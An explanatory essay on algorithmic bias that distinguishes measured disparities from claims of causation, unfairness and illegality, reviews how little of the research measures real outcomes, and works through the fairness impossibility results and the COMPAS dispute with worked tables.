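# Algorithmic Bias: Measured Outcomes Compared with Conceptual and Normative Argument

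## What it means to say an algorithm is biased

An algorithm is biased when it systematically treats or affects groups of people differently and someone judges that difference to be wrong. The algorithms at issue screen job applicants, help banks decide on loans, estimate which defendants will reoffend, and recognise faces. Academic concern predates the present wave of machine learning. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a classification of biases in computer systems in 1996. Wider public attention came in 2016, when the news site ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that many US states and localities use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black people as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much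 of the later research to that dispute.

The term "bias" combines a difference with a judgement about it, and writers often fail to separate the two. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, applies the term to "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" performance or outcomes, so a gap between groups is enough to count. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use it more neutrally for any deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. They cite US labour figures in which women were 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, so both are statistical biases. Whether either is also a moral bias depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be and how it came about, which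 can't be determined from the figures alone. The separate term "disparity" is useful for a measured difference between groups, with no judgement about its cause or fairness.

### One hiring tool, four claims

Suppose an employer buys a tool that scores job applicants and recommends everyone above a cut-off for interview. Two hundred people apply, half from group A and half from group B. Both are protected groups, meaning that discrimination law restricts decisions based on the characteristic their members share, such as race, sex or age. The invented numbers below include whether each applicant would have done the job well, which no real employer knows.

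| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do the job well | 50 | 40 |
| Recommended, and would do well | 40 | 28 |
| Recommended, but would not do well | 10 | 7 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 20% (10 of 50) | 30% (12 of 40) |
| False positive rate | 20% (10 of 50) | 12% (7 of 60) |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable decision, in this case a recommendation. Dividing B's rate by A's gives an impact ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact (a substantially lower selection rate for one group). The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted event occurs, in this case doing the job well. Of the two error rates, the false negative rate is the share of capable applicants whom the tool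 turned down, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it recommended.

Someone who calls an algorithm biased may be making any of four claims: that its results differ between groups, that the algorithm causes the difference, that the difference is unfair, or that the difference is unlawful.

Counting is enough to show that outcomes differ between groups, provided the decisions are on file and each applicant's group is known. The person counting still has to choose which decisions to pool, and different choices can give different but correct results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a firm whose models scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. Across all jobs together, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of about 0.90.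 Analyzing the same records separately by position showed adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions.

The claim that the tool causes the difference needs a comparison, which people often leave unstated. In the table, the gap in selection rates is 15 percentage points. A tool that made no mistakes would have recommended 50 people from A and 40 from B, a gap of 10 points, so by that comparison this tool adds five points. But suppose the recruiters whom the tool replaced would have picked 50 people from A and 30 from B, a gap of 20 points. Compared with them, the tool reduces the gap by five points. Whether the tool widens or narrows the gap for these two hundred people therefore depends on what it is compared with.

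Real hiring is messier, because the tool is one step among several. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff look for candidates on a commercial platform. An employer describes the vacancy, an analyst turns the description into search terms, the platform returns profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice. For mid-salary jobs, women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the men's rate. Neither the agency nor the auditor could see how the platform ranks people, and nobody had recorded which profiles it left out. The shortfall might therefore have begun with the employer's wording, the analyst's search terms, the platform's ranking or the analyst's final pick. (The paper describes the service in the present tense, though its records run only from September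 2017 to September 2022.)

Calling the tool unfair requires a moral standard and a reason to accept it. Imagine a defender and a critic of the tool who agree on every number in the table. The defender points out that 80% of the people it recommends would do well, in both A and B. This is a yes-or-no version of calibration, the property that a given score corresponds to the same probability of the event in every group. The critic replies that the tool turned down 30% of B's capable applicants and only 20% of A's. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool generally cannot equalise the defender's figure and both error rates at once. More data will not settle the dispute, because the two disagree about what an employer owes to applicants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the research literature as having "a hole at its very center", since scholars often don't state what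 they take fairness to require.

Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, note that bias depends on where and for what purpose people use a model as well as on its mathematics, so identical code can be unbiased at one university and biased at another. If the employer in the example offered free training to low scorers instead of turning them away, the same scores would bring more help to group B than to group A.

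The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* warns that equal results on a test do not prove fairness either. It gives the example of tools that rate job candidates on their body language in videos, with no peer-reviewed evidence that body language predicts job performance. Such a tool could treat both groups alike and still wrong every applicant it rejected. But "algorithmic bias" would be the wrong term for that problem, because there would be no difference between the groups.

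Whether a difference is unlawful depends on the country, the setting and the date. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as the employer would by setting a higher cut-off for group B. Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral-looking practice, such as a single cut-off that fewer of B's applicants clear. Disparate impact is unlawful in some settings unless the employer can justify the practice, and European law has a nearly equivalent concept called indirect discrimination. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 plainly barred disparate treatment by employers. Its original wording was less clear about neutral practices with discriminatory effects, according to the law-review article *Networking Away the American Dream*.

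A legal claim therefore requires both a rule in force and facts that fit it, and the stages of proof differ by jurisdiction. The rule can change even when applicants' scores do not. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, are unconstitutional. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the agency had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines.

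### Five kinds of support

People support these claims in five ways, listed here from furthest from real effects on people to closest: conceptual argument, simulation or benchmark data, tests of a real system with constructed inputs, records of a deployed system's decisions, and estimates of what changed for people because an organisation used the system.

A conceptual argument runs from definitions and premises to a conclusion, without data about any particular tool. The table above, which uses invented applicants, is enough to prove that a tool can be equally reliable about the people it recommends from each group and still turn down capable members of one group more often. Fazelpour and Danks reason similarly about universities that train models to predict "student success". If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model trained on first-year grades could disadvantage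 them where one trained on second-year grades would not. That possibility is reason enough for a university to think hard about its outcome label, the recorded quantity that stands in for what the decision is about. The argument doesn't establish whether the first year is harder for minority students at a given university, or how many admissions decisions the choice of label would change.

Simulation and benchmark studies run code on data invented or assembled for research. They are useful for checking whether a method works and for simulating how a system behaves over time. Researchers have used them to study how predictive policing's past decisions can influence its later ones. Their weakness is that the data can be far removed from the decision at issue. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a method for finding individual decisions that would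 change if the applicant's group were different. The two real datasets in its tests are Adult, which holds census records about income, and COMPAS, which holds records of criminal defendants. The screening model for Adult had an impact ratio of 0.078 by sex, which is an enormous disparity, but the people in Adult were not applying for jobs. The figure confirms that the method had a disparity to detect, but it is not evidence of how large the gap is in any hiring tool that employers use.

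Researchers can also test a real system with invented applicants. In a correspondence test, they submit matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this with employers in a well-known 2004 experiment, before automated screening was common, and résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names. Because the researchers controlled everything else on the résumés, they could attribute the gap to the names. They could be less sure what employers inferred from the names, since a name can suggest social class as well as race. *Testing discrimination in practice* adds that the size of such an effect may mean little outside the experiment, because real applicants from different groups also differ in where they live and where they studied, and matched pairs hold those differences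 fixed. Some tools are hard to test this way because their inputs include no name to change. For example, pymetrics scored people on their gameplay.

A deployed system is one whose outputs affect decisions about real people. Records of its decisions are the natural place to learn how often something happens. Bommasani and colleagues had records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. They could follow the same applicant from one employer to another, which no single employer's records would have allowed. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received a "do not recommend" for all ten, more than would be expected by chance.

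The same records are missing a lot of information. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the data stop at the recommendation, before any employer chose whom to interview or hire. The models made the recommendations, so they produced the gap in them, but the records don't show whether recruiters working without the models would have left a smaller or larger gap. The records are also historical, and another company acquired pymetrics in August 2022.

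To estimate how an organisation's use of a system affected people, a researcher needs to know what would have happened to similar people without it. The most reliable way to find out is to assign applicants at random to the hiring tool or the old process, but employers may be unable or unwilling to do this. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes two substitutes that also apply to the hiring tool.

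One method relies on timing. If ten employers adopt the tool in different years, a researcher can compare the change in group B's share of hires at each adopter with the change over the same months at employers that had not yet adopted it. The estimate will be wrong if something else that affects this share changed when the tool was adopted, such as a new head of recruitment who began advertising in different places.

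The other approach relies on the cut-off. Applicants who scored just above it and just below it are nearly alike, except that only those above got the recommendation, so the recommendation probably caused any difference in their later earnings. This works only for applicants close to the cut-off, who may be few, and it measures the effect of being recommended, not the effect of replacing recruiters with software. However good the estimate, judging the change to be a wrong also requires a moral or legal premise.

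A study further along this order is closer to real effects, but it isn't better for every question. An employer deciding what should count as a "good worker" before the tool is in use has no records of how often a harm occurs, but argument can still show that the harm is possible. A researcher who wants to know whether a name alone changes a score will learn more from a few thousand matched pairs than from a million real applications, because real applicants differ in many ways besides their names.

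Studies of real-life decisions can also be badly designed. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that the share of favourable rulings in parole hearings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero just before the judges' food break. The finding became a popular example of human fallibility. Later that year Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard examined the order in which the court heard cases and found that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole far less often, came last in each session.

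## How much of the research measures real outcomes

Only a small share of the published research on algorithmic bias reports what a deployed system decided or estimates how it affected people. That share is hard to estimate because the teams that have counted papers searched different literatures for different purposes, and only one of the teams discussed below counted the studies that had observed real outcomes.

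In an early review, *Algorithmic bias: review, synthesis, and future research directions*, Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei (2021) concluded that most studies discussed algorithmic bias conceptually and only a limited number examined it empirically. They searched eight databases, the proceedings of an information-systems conference and a repository of working papers for phrases such as "algorithmic fairness" and "AI bias", and found 227 articles from 2010 to 2019. They kept the 146 that were mainly about bias with social consequences, then dropped 90 as too technical, which left 56.

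The 90 excluded papers mostly proposed mathematical methods for detecting or reducing bias, and they either offered proofs or tested the methods on data. Many researchers would call the papers that tested methods on data empirical. Because the 90 papers made up 62% of the relevant articles, including them could change the literature's classification from mostly conceptual to mostly empirical.

Even among the 56, most of the empirical papers recorded people's worries about biased algorithms and what practitioners said they needed to deal with them. Two papers tested whether a machine's advice sways human judgement, though neither measured a decision by a court or an employer. In one, AI ratings of faces shifted people's estimates of age and beauty. In the other, risk scores had only a small effect on people's predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend.

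### More data, but few outcomes

The 2021 conclusion, taken literally, is out of date. *How is fairness measured in practice?* (Putman, Lewis and Rudoler, 2026) searched three databases up to March 2025 for peer-reviewed papers that applied a definition of bias or fairness to an algorithm's predictions using real-world data. It found almost none from 2015 and more than 100 from 2024. Over 90% of the papers appeared since 2021, after Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei's search period ended.

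Of the 312 papers that Putman and colleagues analysed, 88.1% compared one algorithm with another. Such a comparison shows which model has the smaller gap between groups, but not how either compares with the people it might replace. Only eight papers, or 2.6%, compared an algorithm with human predictions for the same task. About half of the papers were written to present something new, such as an algorithm or a fairness measure. None had consulted the people to whom the algorithm was applied, and two had consulted the people who apply it.

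Putman and colleagues offer a reasonable partial defence. When an algorithm already makes the decision, a new one should be compared with it, and collecting expert human predictions takes time and usually requires ethics approval. They also name exceptions, including work by Gerchick and colleagues on a tool that predicts child neglect, and by Imai and colleagues on the Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial. But they did not record how many of the 312 papers studied an algorithm that was in use.

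The most direct count comes from medicine. In December 2023 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, published *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a review that Congress had requested. It covers 58 studies published between January 2011 and February 2023. Seven managed patients with an algorithm or reported what happened to patients. In the other 51, researchers simulated how an algorithm, or a change to one, would have affected care if clinicians had used it as the researchers assumed. Most of the algorithms they studied most often were already in use, so a lack of real-world use does not fully explain the reliance on simulation.

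Simulations in kidney research can leave out much of what happens to patients. Of the 44 studies in the review that looked at ways to reduce disparities, 21 concerned an equation that estimates kidney function and used to include an adjustment for Black patients. Researchers can remove the adjustment, recalculate existing blood results and count how many Black patients would qualify for a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease. Most of the studies that did this found an increase. The recalculation does not measure whether those patients then get a transplant, which also depends on whether a doctor refers them, a transplant centre accepts them and a kidney becomes available. According to the review, patients whose estimated kidney function is lower after the change may also lose access to some drugs and clinical trials.

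The same caution applies to the review's best-known type of result, the tally. Seventeen studies examined how algorithms affect racial and ethnic disparities. Eleven found that algorithms perpetuate or worsen the disparities, five found that they may reduce them, and one found no difference. Only three of the 17 had data on real outcomes, so at least eight of the 11 unfavourable findings rest on simulation. None of the 17 was a randomised trial. HCN's *Algorithms at the Intersection of Technology and Equity in Healthcare* summarises a later version of the review, which extended the search to September 2023 and reached 63 studies. Fifty-one were modelling studies and one was a randomised trial.

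Audits start from a named system, but researchers can examine that system without learning how it affected anyone, for instance by feeding it test images and counting its mistakes. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, leaving out studies of models that researchers had trained themselves as illustrations. Most of the papers were case studies of a particular product, model or algorithm, typically one in use. Fifteen were what the team calls ecosystem audits, which look at the people and institutions around a system. For one of these, researchers held workshops with front-line workers and families affected by child-welfare algorithms.

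*Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* (Urman et al., 2024) reviewed 128 audits of systems that the public can use directly, from a search in October 2023. Thirty-one were mainly about discrimination, and most of the rest were about the quality or slant of search results and recommendations. Of the 31, 12 examined how a system portrays groups, such as gender stereotypes in image search, and eight examined whether it charges people different prices. The usual method was scraping, which involves running searches or visiting shopping sites, sometimes posing as a particular kind of user, and saving the results. Scraping can show that a job site lists women lower down the page, but not who was hired.

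Newer reviews show little sign that research is shifting towards measuring outcomes. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, examined 95 software-engineering papers from a search updated in September 2025. They found that the work was largely academic, with little industry collaboration, and that most of the methods were still some way from ready for industrial use. Researchers can't measure a method's effects on real applicants or patients until an organisation uses it. Studies of real decisions still appear, including the 2026 research on pymetrics and on Barcelona's employment agency.

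### What researchers call empirical

*Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2022) reviews 58 empirical studies, coincidentally the same number as AHRQ, all on how fair people think algorithms are. These perceptions matter because people may complain about a system they consider unfair or refuse to use it. But a survey of the public can't show whether a bank's software turned down more women than men, and people may well approve of a system with a large disparity if nobody has told them about it. Readers could easily mistake 58 empirical studies on algorithmic fairness for tests of 58 algorithms.

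In technical papers, "empirical" usually means that the researchers ran an experiment on data. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which presents a larger collection of datasets for fairness research, argues that a few benchmarks dominate these experiments and that researchers often choose them because they are convenient or popular. Two standard benchmarks are the Adult census records from 1994 and the COMPAS records of criminal defendants.

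Jay Barach's *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (August 2026), for example, tests its method only on those two datasets. The paper is about applicant tracking systems, the software that employers use to sort applications, but Barach had no access to one. He trained a simple statistical model on Adult to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and treated a high predicted income as a decision to advance the applicant to the next hiring stage. In the records, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women earned that much, so a model that learned to predict income would be expected to favour men.

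The paper describes "a real harmed candidate" whom the model scored at 28.1 and rejected, and who would have scored 66.3 with the sex, race and age information neutralised. The candidate's record came from a census survey, and no employer rejected them. Barach acknowledges that he audited his own models and that the size of any disparity in a commercial system would differ.

COMPAS is a slightly different case because courts used the tool, so an analysis of its original scores and later arrests is evidence about the tool itself. Many technical papers, including Barach's, use the records to train a new model, and any disparity they report comes from that new model.

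Benchmark results are generally easier to check than studies of company records, because anyone can download the Adult dataset, run Barach's published code and check his numbers. Shared data is also well suited to comparing two methods of detecting bias. But it is misleading to cite a figure from such a comparison as a fact about hiring.

### Two famous cases

Writers often cite Amazon's résumé tool and the Apple Card to show that algorithmic bias is more than a theoretical worry, but the evidence behind the two cases differs greatly.

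In October 2018 the Reuters journalist Jeffrey Dastin, citing anonymous sources familiar with the project, reported that Amazon had built and abandoned a recruiting program. They said Amazon had trained the program on ten years of past résumés, most of them from men, and that it had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club. Engineers corrected for the terms they had found but could not be sure that the program would not discriminate in some other way. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations but had not relied on them alone.

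The evidence is testimony from insiders about an internal experiment. There is no obvious reason to doubt it, and it is credible evidence that a model trained on past applicants can learn to penalise signs of being a woman. But the report gave no selection rates for women and men, and it did not show that any woman had lost a job because of the tool.

Later papers have not always kept to this. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) accurately describes an internal tool that learned to penalise the word. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei wrote that Amazon "stopped using algorithmic systems for making recruitment decisions", which implies that such systems had been making them. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) cites the same Reuters report for "hiring algorithms that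 systematically downgrade qualified female candidates". The plural and the present tense suggest several tools still in use, but the report described a single tool that had been abandoned.

In November 2019 several Apple Card customers complained publicly that the card had given women far lower credit limits than their husbands. Some of the couples shared their finances, and in some cases the wife had the better credit score. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state and interviewed people who had complained. In its March 2021 report, it found no unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or through disparate impact, but criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

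The complaints were a good reason to investigate, but they could not have settled the matter. The few couples who compared their credit limits and were angry enough to post about them were not a representative sample of applicants, and spouses who share a bank account can have different credit histories. The regulator's finding deserves much more weight because the regulator had records that the complainants lacked.

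The investigation, however, addressed a legal question. Women could have received lower credit limits on average without any breach of the law if the difference came from factors that a lender may consider, such as income. Whether such a gap would be fair is a separate question. Apple still offers the card, but the investigation covered only decisions made before March 2021.

Papers still repeat the accusation against the Apple Card more than they report the finding. Baker, Hawn and Lee, in a chapter on education that the OECD published in 2023, list gender bias in credit limits as an example of harm from algorithms and cite two press articles from 2019. Chien and colleagues count the Apple Card among 15 US enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination and cite a 2021 document from the regulator, but only as a source for the allegation. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei are more careful and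 say only that the card's algorithm "has been accused".

### The places, people and decisions that researchers study least

Of the 128 audits that Urman and colleagues reviewed, 73 covered the United States and 23 covered Germany, the next most common country. Five covered Brazil, and four covered India along with several other countries. Ninety-four audits looked at content in English, one included Mandarin Chinese, and none focused on Hindi. Starke and colleagues found a similar skew in the studies of opinion they reviewed, nearly all of which came from Western democracies.

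*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts fewer than twenty published audits and assessments from the Global South, of which only a handful are independent audits of deployed systems. All three academic audits it found in South Asia were in India and tested commercial software interfaces, not the systems public bodies were using. Results from elsewhere can't simply fill the gap, because an audit built around American racial categories, for example, would miss discrimination by caste.

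The research also covers a narrow range of groups. Thirty-two of the audits in Urman's review considered some group characteristic. Of those, 31 included gender, and 28 treated it as binary. Thirteen looked at age and 11 at race or ethnicity, seven of those only in the United States. Two covered sexuality and one covered religion. None covered disability, although job applicants suing Workday, which sells screening software, have alleged discrimination based on disability as well as race and age. In education, Baker and colleagues found that most research was American and concentrated on race, nationality and gender, the details researchers can most easily get. They found much less on rural pupils or the children of military families.

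The discrimination audits in Urman's review are concentrated in search (13) and online shopping (11), which anyone with a browser can study. The review left out systems that ordinary people can't interact with, such as police face recognition, so it can't show how well researchers cover them. Health has received more attention than most fields, but unevenly. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a finding by Ingraham and colleagues that only five of 84 studies of decision-support tools for surgery reported any analysis of equity. In the other 79, a tool could have worked much worse for one group without the paper showing it.

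### What a count of papers cannot tell

Combining these reviews into a single percentage would be a mistake because they overlap, define their subject differently, and each leave out something that affects the answer.

| Review | Papers analysed | Period searched | Among the things left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei | 56 | 2010–2019 | Highly technical papers |
| Birhane and colleagues | 341 | 2018–2022 | Economics and sociology venues; general science journals |
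| AHRQ | 58 | January 2011–February 2023 | Fields other than healthcare |
| Urman and colleagues | 128 | To October 2023 | Systems the public cannot use directly |
| Putman and colleagues | 312 | January 2015–March 2025 | Papers without real-world data |
| Nepomuceno and Petrillo | 95 | To September 2025 | Papers not in English or under eight pages |

Some of these exclusions probably make outcome studies look scarcer than they are. Economists and sociologists were studying discrimination with field experiments and official records long before computer scientists took up the subject, and a review of computing conferences will miss much of their published work on algorithms. The AHRQ figure covers only medicine, but it is less likely to undercount outcome studies because it comes from a search of medical databases followed by a check of what each study observed.

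Counting papers also gives each one the same weight, so the pymetrics study of millions of applications counts as much as Barach's test on two public datasets. If a field produced one excellent study of outcomes in a system used on millions of people, and fifty small experiments on the Adult dataset, only one paper in 51 would measure real outcomes. That one study might still be enough to decide what to do about the system.

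The share of papers that find a disparity also doesn't measure the share of systems that have one, because researchers tend to audit systems they already suspect, and someone proposing a new way to reduce bias needs a biased model to try it on. Eleven unfavourable findings out of 17 in the AHRQ review therefore don't mean that about two-thirds of medical algorithms make disparities worse.

Reviewers can count only published work. According to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, only one hired firm's audit of a deployed AI system in Latin America has been published in full. Eticas completed that audit, of a system called Robot Laura used with patients in Brazil, in 2021. Between 2019 and 2021 Eticas also audited a national child-welfare risk model and a national job-matching system in the region, but neither report was published.

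## What can be shown by argument alone

Scholars have used argument alone to explain how a model can become biased and to prove that some fairness goals conflict. They have also argued about which of those goals matter, but with much less agreement.

### How a model can come to disadvantage a group

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a law-review article about employment, describes five ways a model built from past data can disadvantage a protected group. The employer's hiring tool could do so in any of these ways.

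The employer must first choose a target, or outcome label, and might settle for how long people stayed in the job. If women at the firm have tended to leave sooner than men, perhaps because it offers little parental leave, the model will rank female applicants lower even if they would do the work just as well. This could happen even if the model predicted length of service perfectly.

Training examples can make a model biased because past decisions were prejudiced or because the records leave some people out. Barocas and Selbst give the example of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which in the 1980s screened applicants with a program designed to reproduce its earlier admissions decisions. Those decisions had disfavoured women and ethnic minorities, and the program did the same. As an example of missing records, if an employer has hired hardly anyone over 50, a model has few examples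 from which to learn which older applicants would be good workers.

Features are the details the model receives about each person. Suppose the employer's files list the university each applicant attended but nothing about what they achieved there. If most of group B's strongest applicants went to less famous universities, the model can't distinguish them from weaker graduates of the same universities, and it will underrate them. More detailed information might solve the problem, but it costs money to collect.

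After race is removed from the data, other features can still reveal information about it. In a segregated city, the length of an applicant's commute may help predict how soon they will quit and may also be a proxy for race. In the slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019), Barocas notes that there is no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must correlate with race before it is worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it anyway.

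An employer who wants to exclude group B can also do any of these things on purpose and point to the software's apparent neutrality, which is called masking. Barocas and Selbst thought deliberate cases were rare and called the discrimination "almost always an unintentional emergent property of the algorithm's use". They may be right, but an account of the five routes can't show how often discrimination is deliberate, and a well-masked case would look unintentional.

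The same limit applies to the other four routes. We cannot tell from the account how many hiring tools have a badly chosen target, how large the resulting disparity is, or even which group it favours. If members of group B tend to stay longer in their jobs, for example, a model that predicts length of service will favour them. The St George's case proves only that one school took one of the routes. An employer or auditor can still use the list to decide where to look for bias.

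### Why two reasonable tests conflict

The imaginary defender of the hiring tool judged it by how often its recommendations were right, and the critic judged it by how often it turned down capable people. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used one equation to show why a tool can't usually treat two groups equally by both standards. Her subject was criminal risk assessment, where a "positive" is a high-risk label, so a false positive harms the person who receives it. Four quantities describe how such a tool performs in one group:

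- *p* is the base rate of reoffending.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, here the shares of non-reoffenders labelled high risk and of reoffenders labelled low risk.

The equation comes from counting people. In a group of N defendants, pN reoffend, and the tool labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. The other (1 − p)N do not reoffend, and the tool labels (1 − p)N × FPR of them high risk. The PPV determines how many mistaken labels there are for each correct one, which is (1 − PPV)/PPV. With a PPV of 0.6, for example, there are four mistaken labels for every six correct ones. The number of mistaken labels must therefore equal the number of correct ones multiplied by that ratio:

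(1 − p)N × FPR = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only p/(1 − p) differs on the right side of the equation, so their false positive rates must differ. The table shows the calculation for two invented groups, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

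| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Labelled high risk, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% (200 of 500) | 17% (120 of 700) |

A designer can change which measure is unequal between the groups but can't make them all equal. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 17% while keeping its PPV at 60%, the tool would have to miss 74% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40% in the other group. Alternatively, the tool could have false positive and false negative rates of 40% in both groups, but a high-risk label would then be right 60% of the time in the first group and only 39% of the time in the second. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal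 or if the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

Many tools give a probability instead of a yes-or-no label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for these tools in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: scores should be calibrated within each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

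Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who don't, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x + y) = y. For any given x and y, at most one value of p solves this equation, so a calibrated score cannot have the same x and y in two groups with different base rates. The exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0 and both sides of the equation are zero for any base rate.

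The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies equally to a judge's private estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to an argument about COMPAS that began in May 2016. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public-records request. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release. They matched names and dates of birth to criminal records through April 2016. When they checked a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% had errors.

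COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters counted scores of 5 and above, which the company labels medium or high, as "higher risk". They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor violations. They compared Black and white defendants with two years of follow-up.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
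| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias mainly on the two error rates. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, analysed the same data and rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*. It pointed to the predictive values, which showed that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, so a judge could read it the same way for both. The company called the difference in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. In July 2016 ProPublica replied that this was "true, but not the whole story".

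By then the two sides agreed on most of the arithmetic. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica quoted, said that such a tool might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A judge who sees a higher-risk label wants to know how likely the person is to be arrested again. Among the 2,174 Black defendants with that label, 1,369 were. A defendant who will stay out of trouble cares about the chance of getting the label anyway. Among the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 got it.

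The two calculations are easy to confuse. In its July reply, ProPublica described the 45% as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified. That share was actually 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants.

Northpointe objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the racial gap was wider when only high scores counted. By that measure, Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to be labeled higher risk. Chouldechova's analysis supports ProPublica on this point, since she found unequal error rates across the range of cut-offs. She also found that the scores were roughly calibrated, which supports Northpointe.

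Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (September 2016), went further and called ProPublica's analysis faulty. They used its data to compare rearrest rates at each risk level. Among people labelled low risk, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. They argued that, by the usual standards of psychological testing, a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups, and that a difference in average scores is not enough to show bias. They also objected that the company had designed the scales ProPublica studied for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That criticism is fair, but it applies at least as much to Broward County, which was using the scores for defendants awaiting trial.

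ProPublica also had evidence that did not depend on comparing error rates. After adjusting for age, sex, previous crimes and whether the person went on to reoffend, it found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. But the adjustment used only three age bands, and age strongly predicted the score. If Black defendants tended to be younger than white defendants within a band, some of the apparent effect of race could have been an effect of age.

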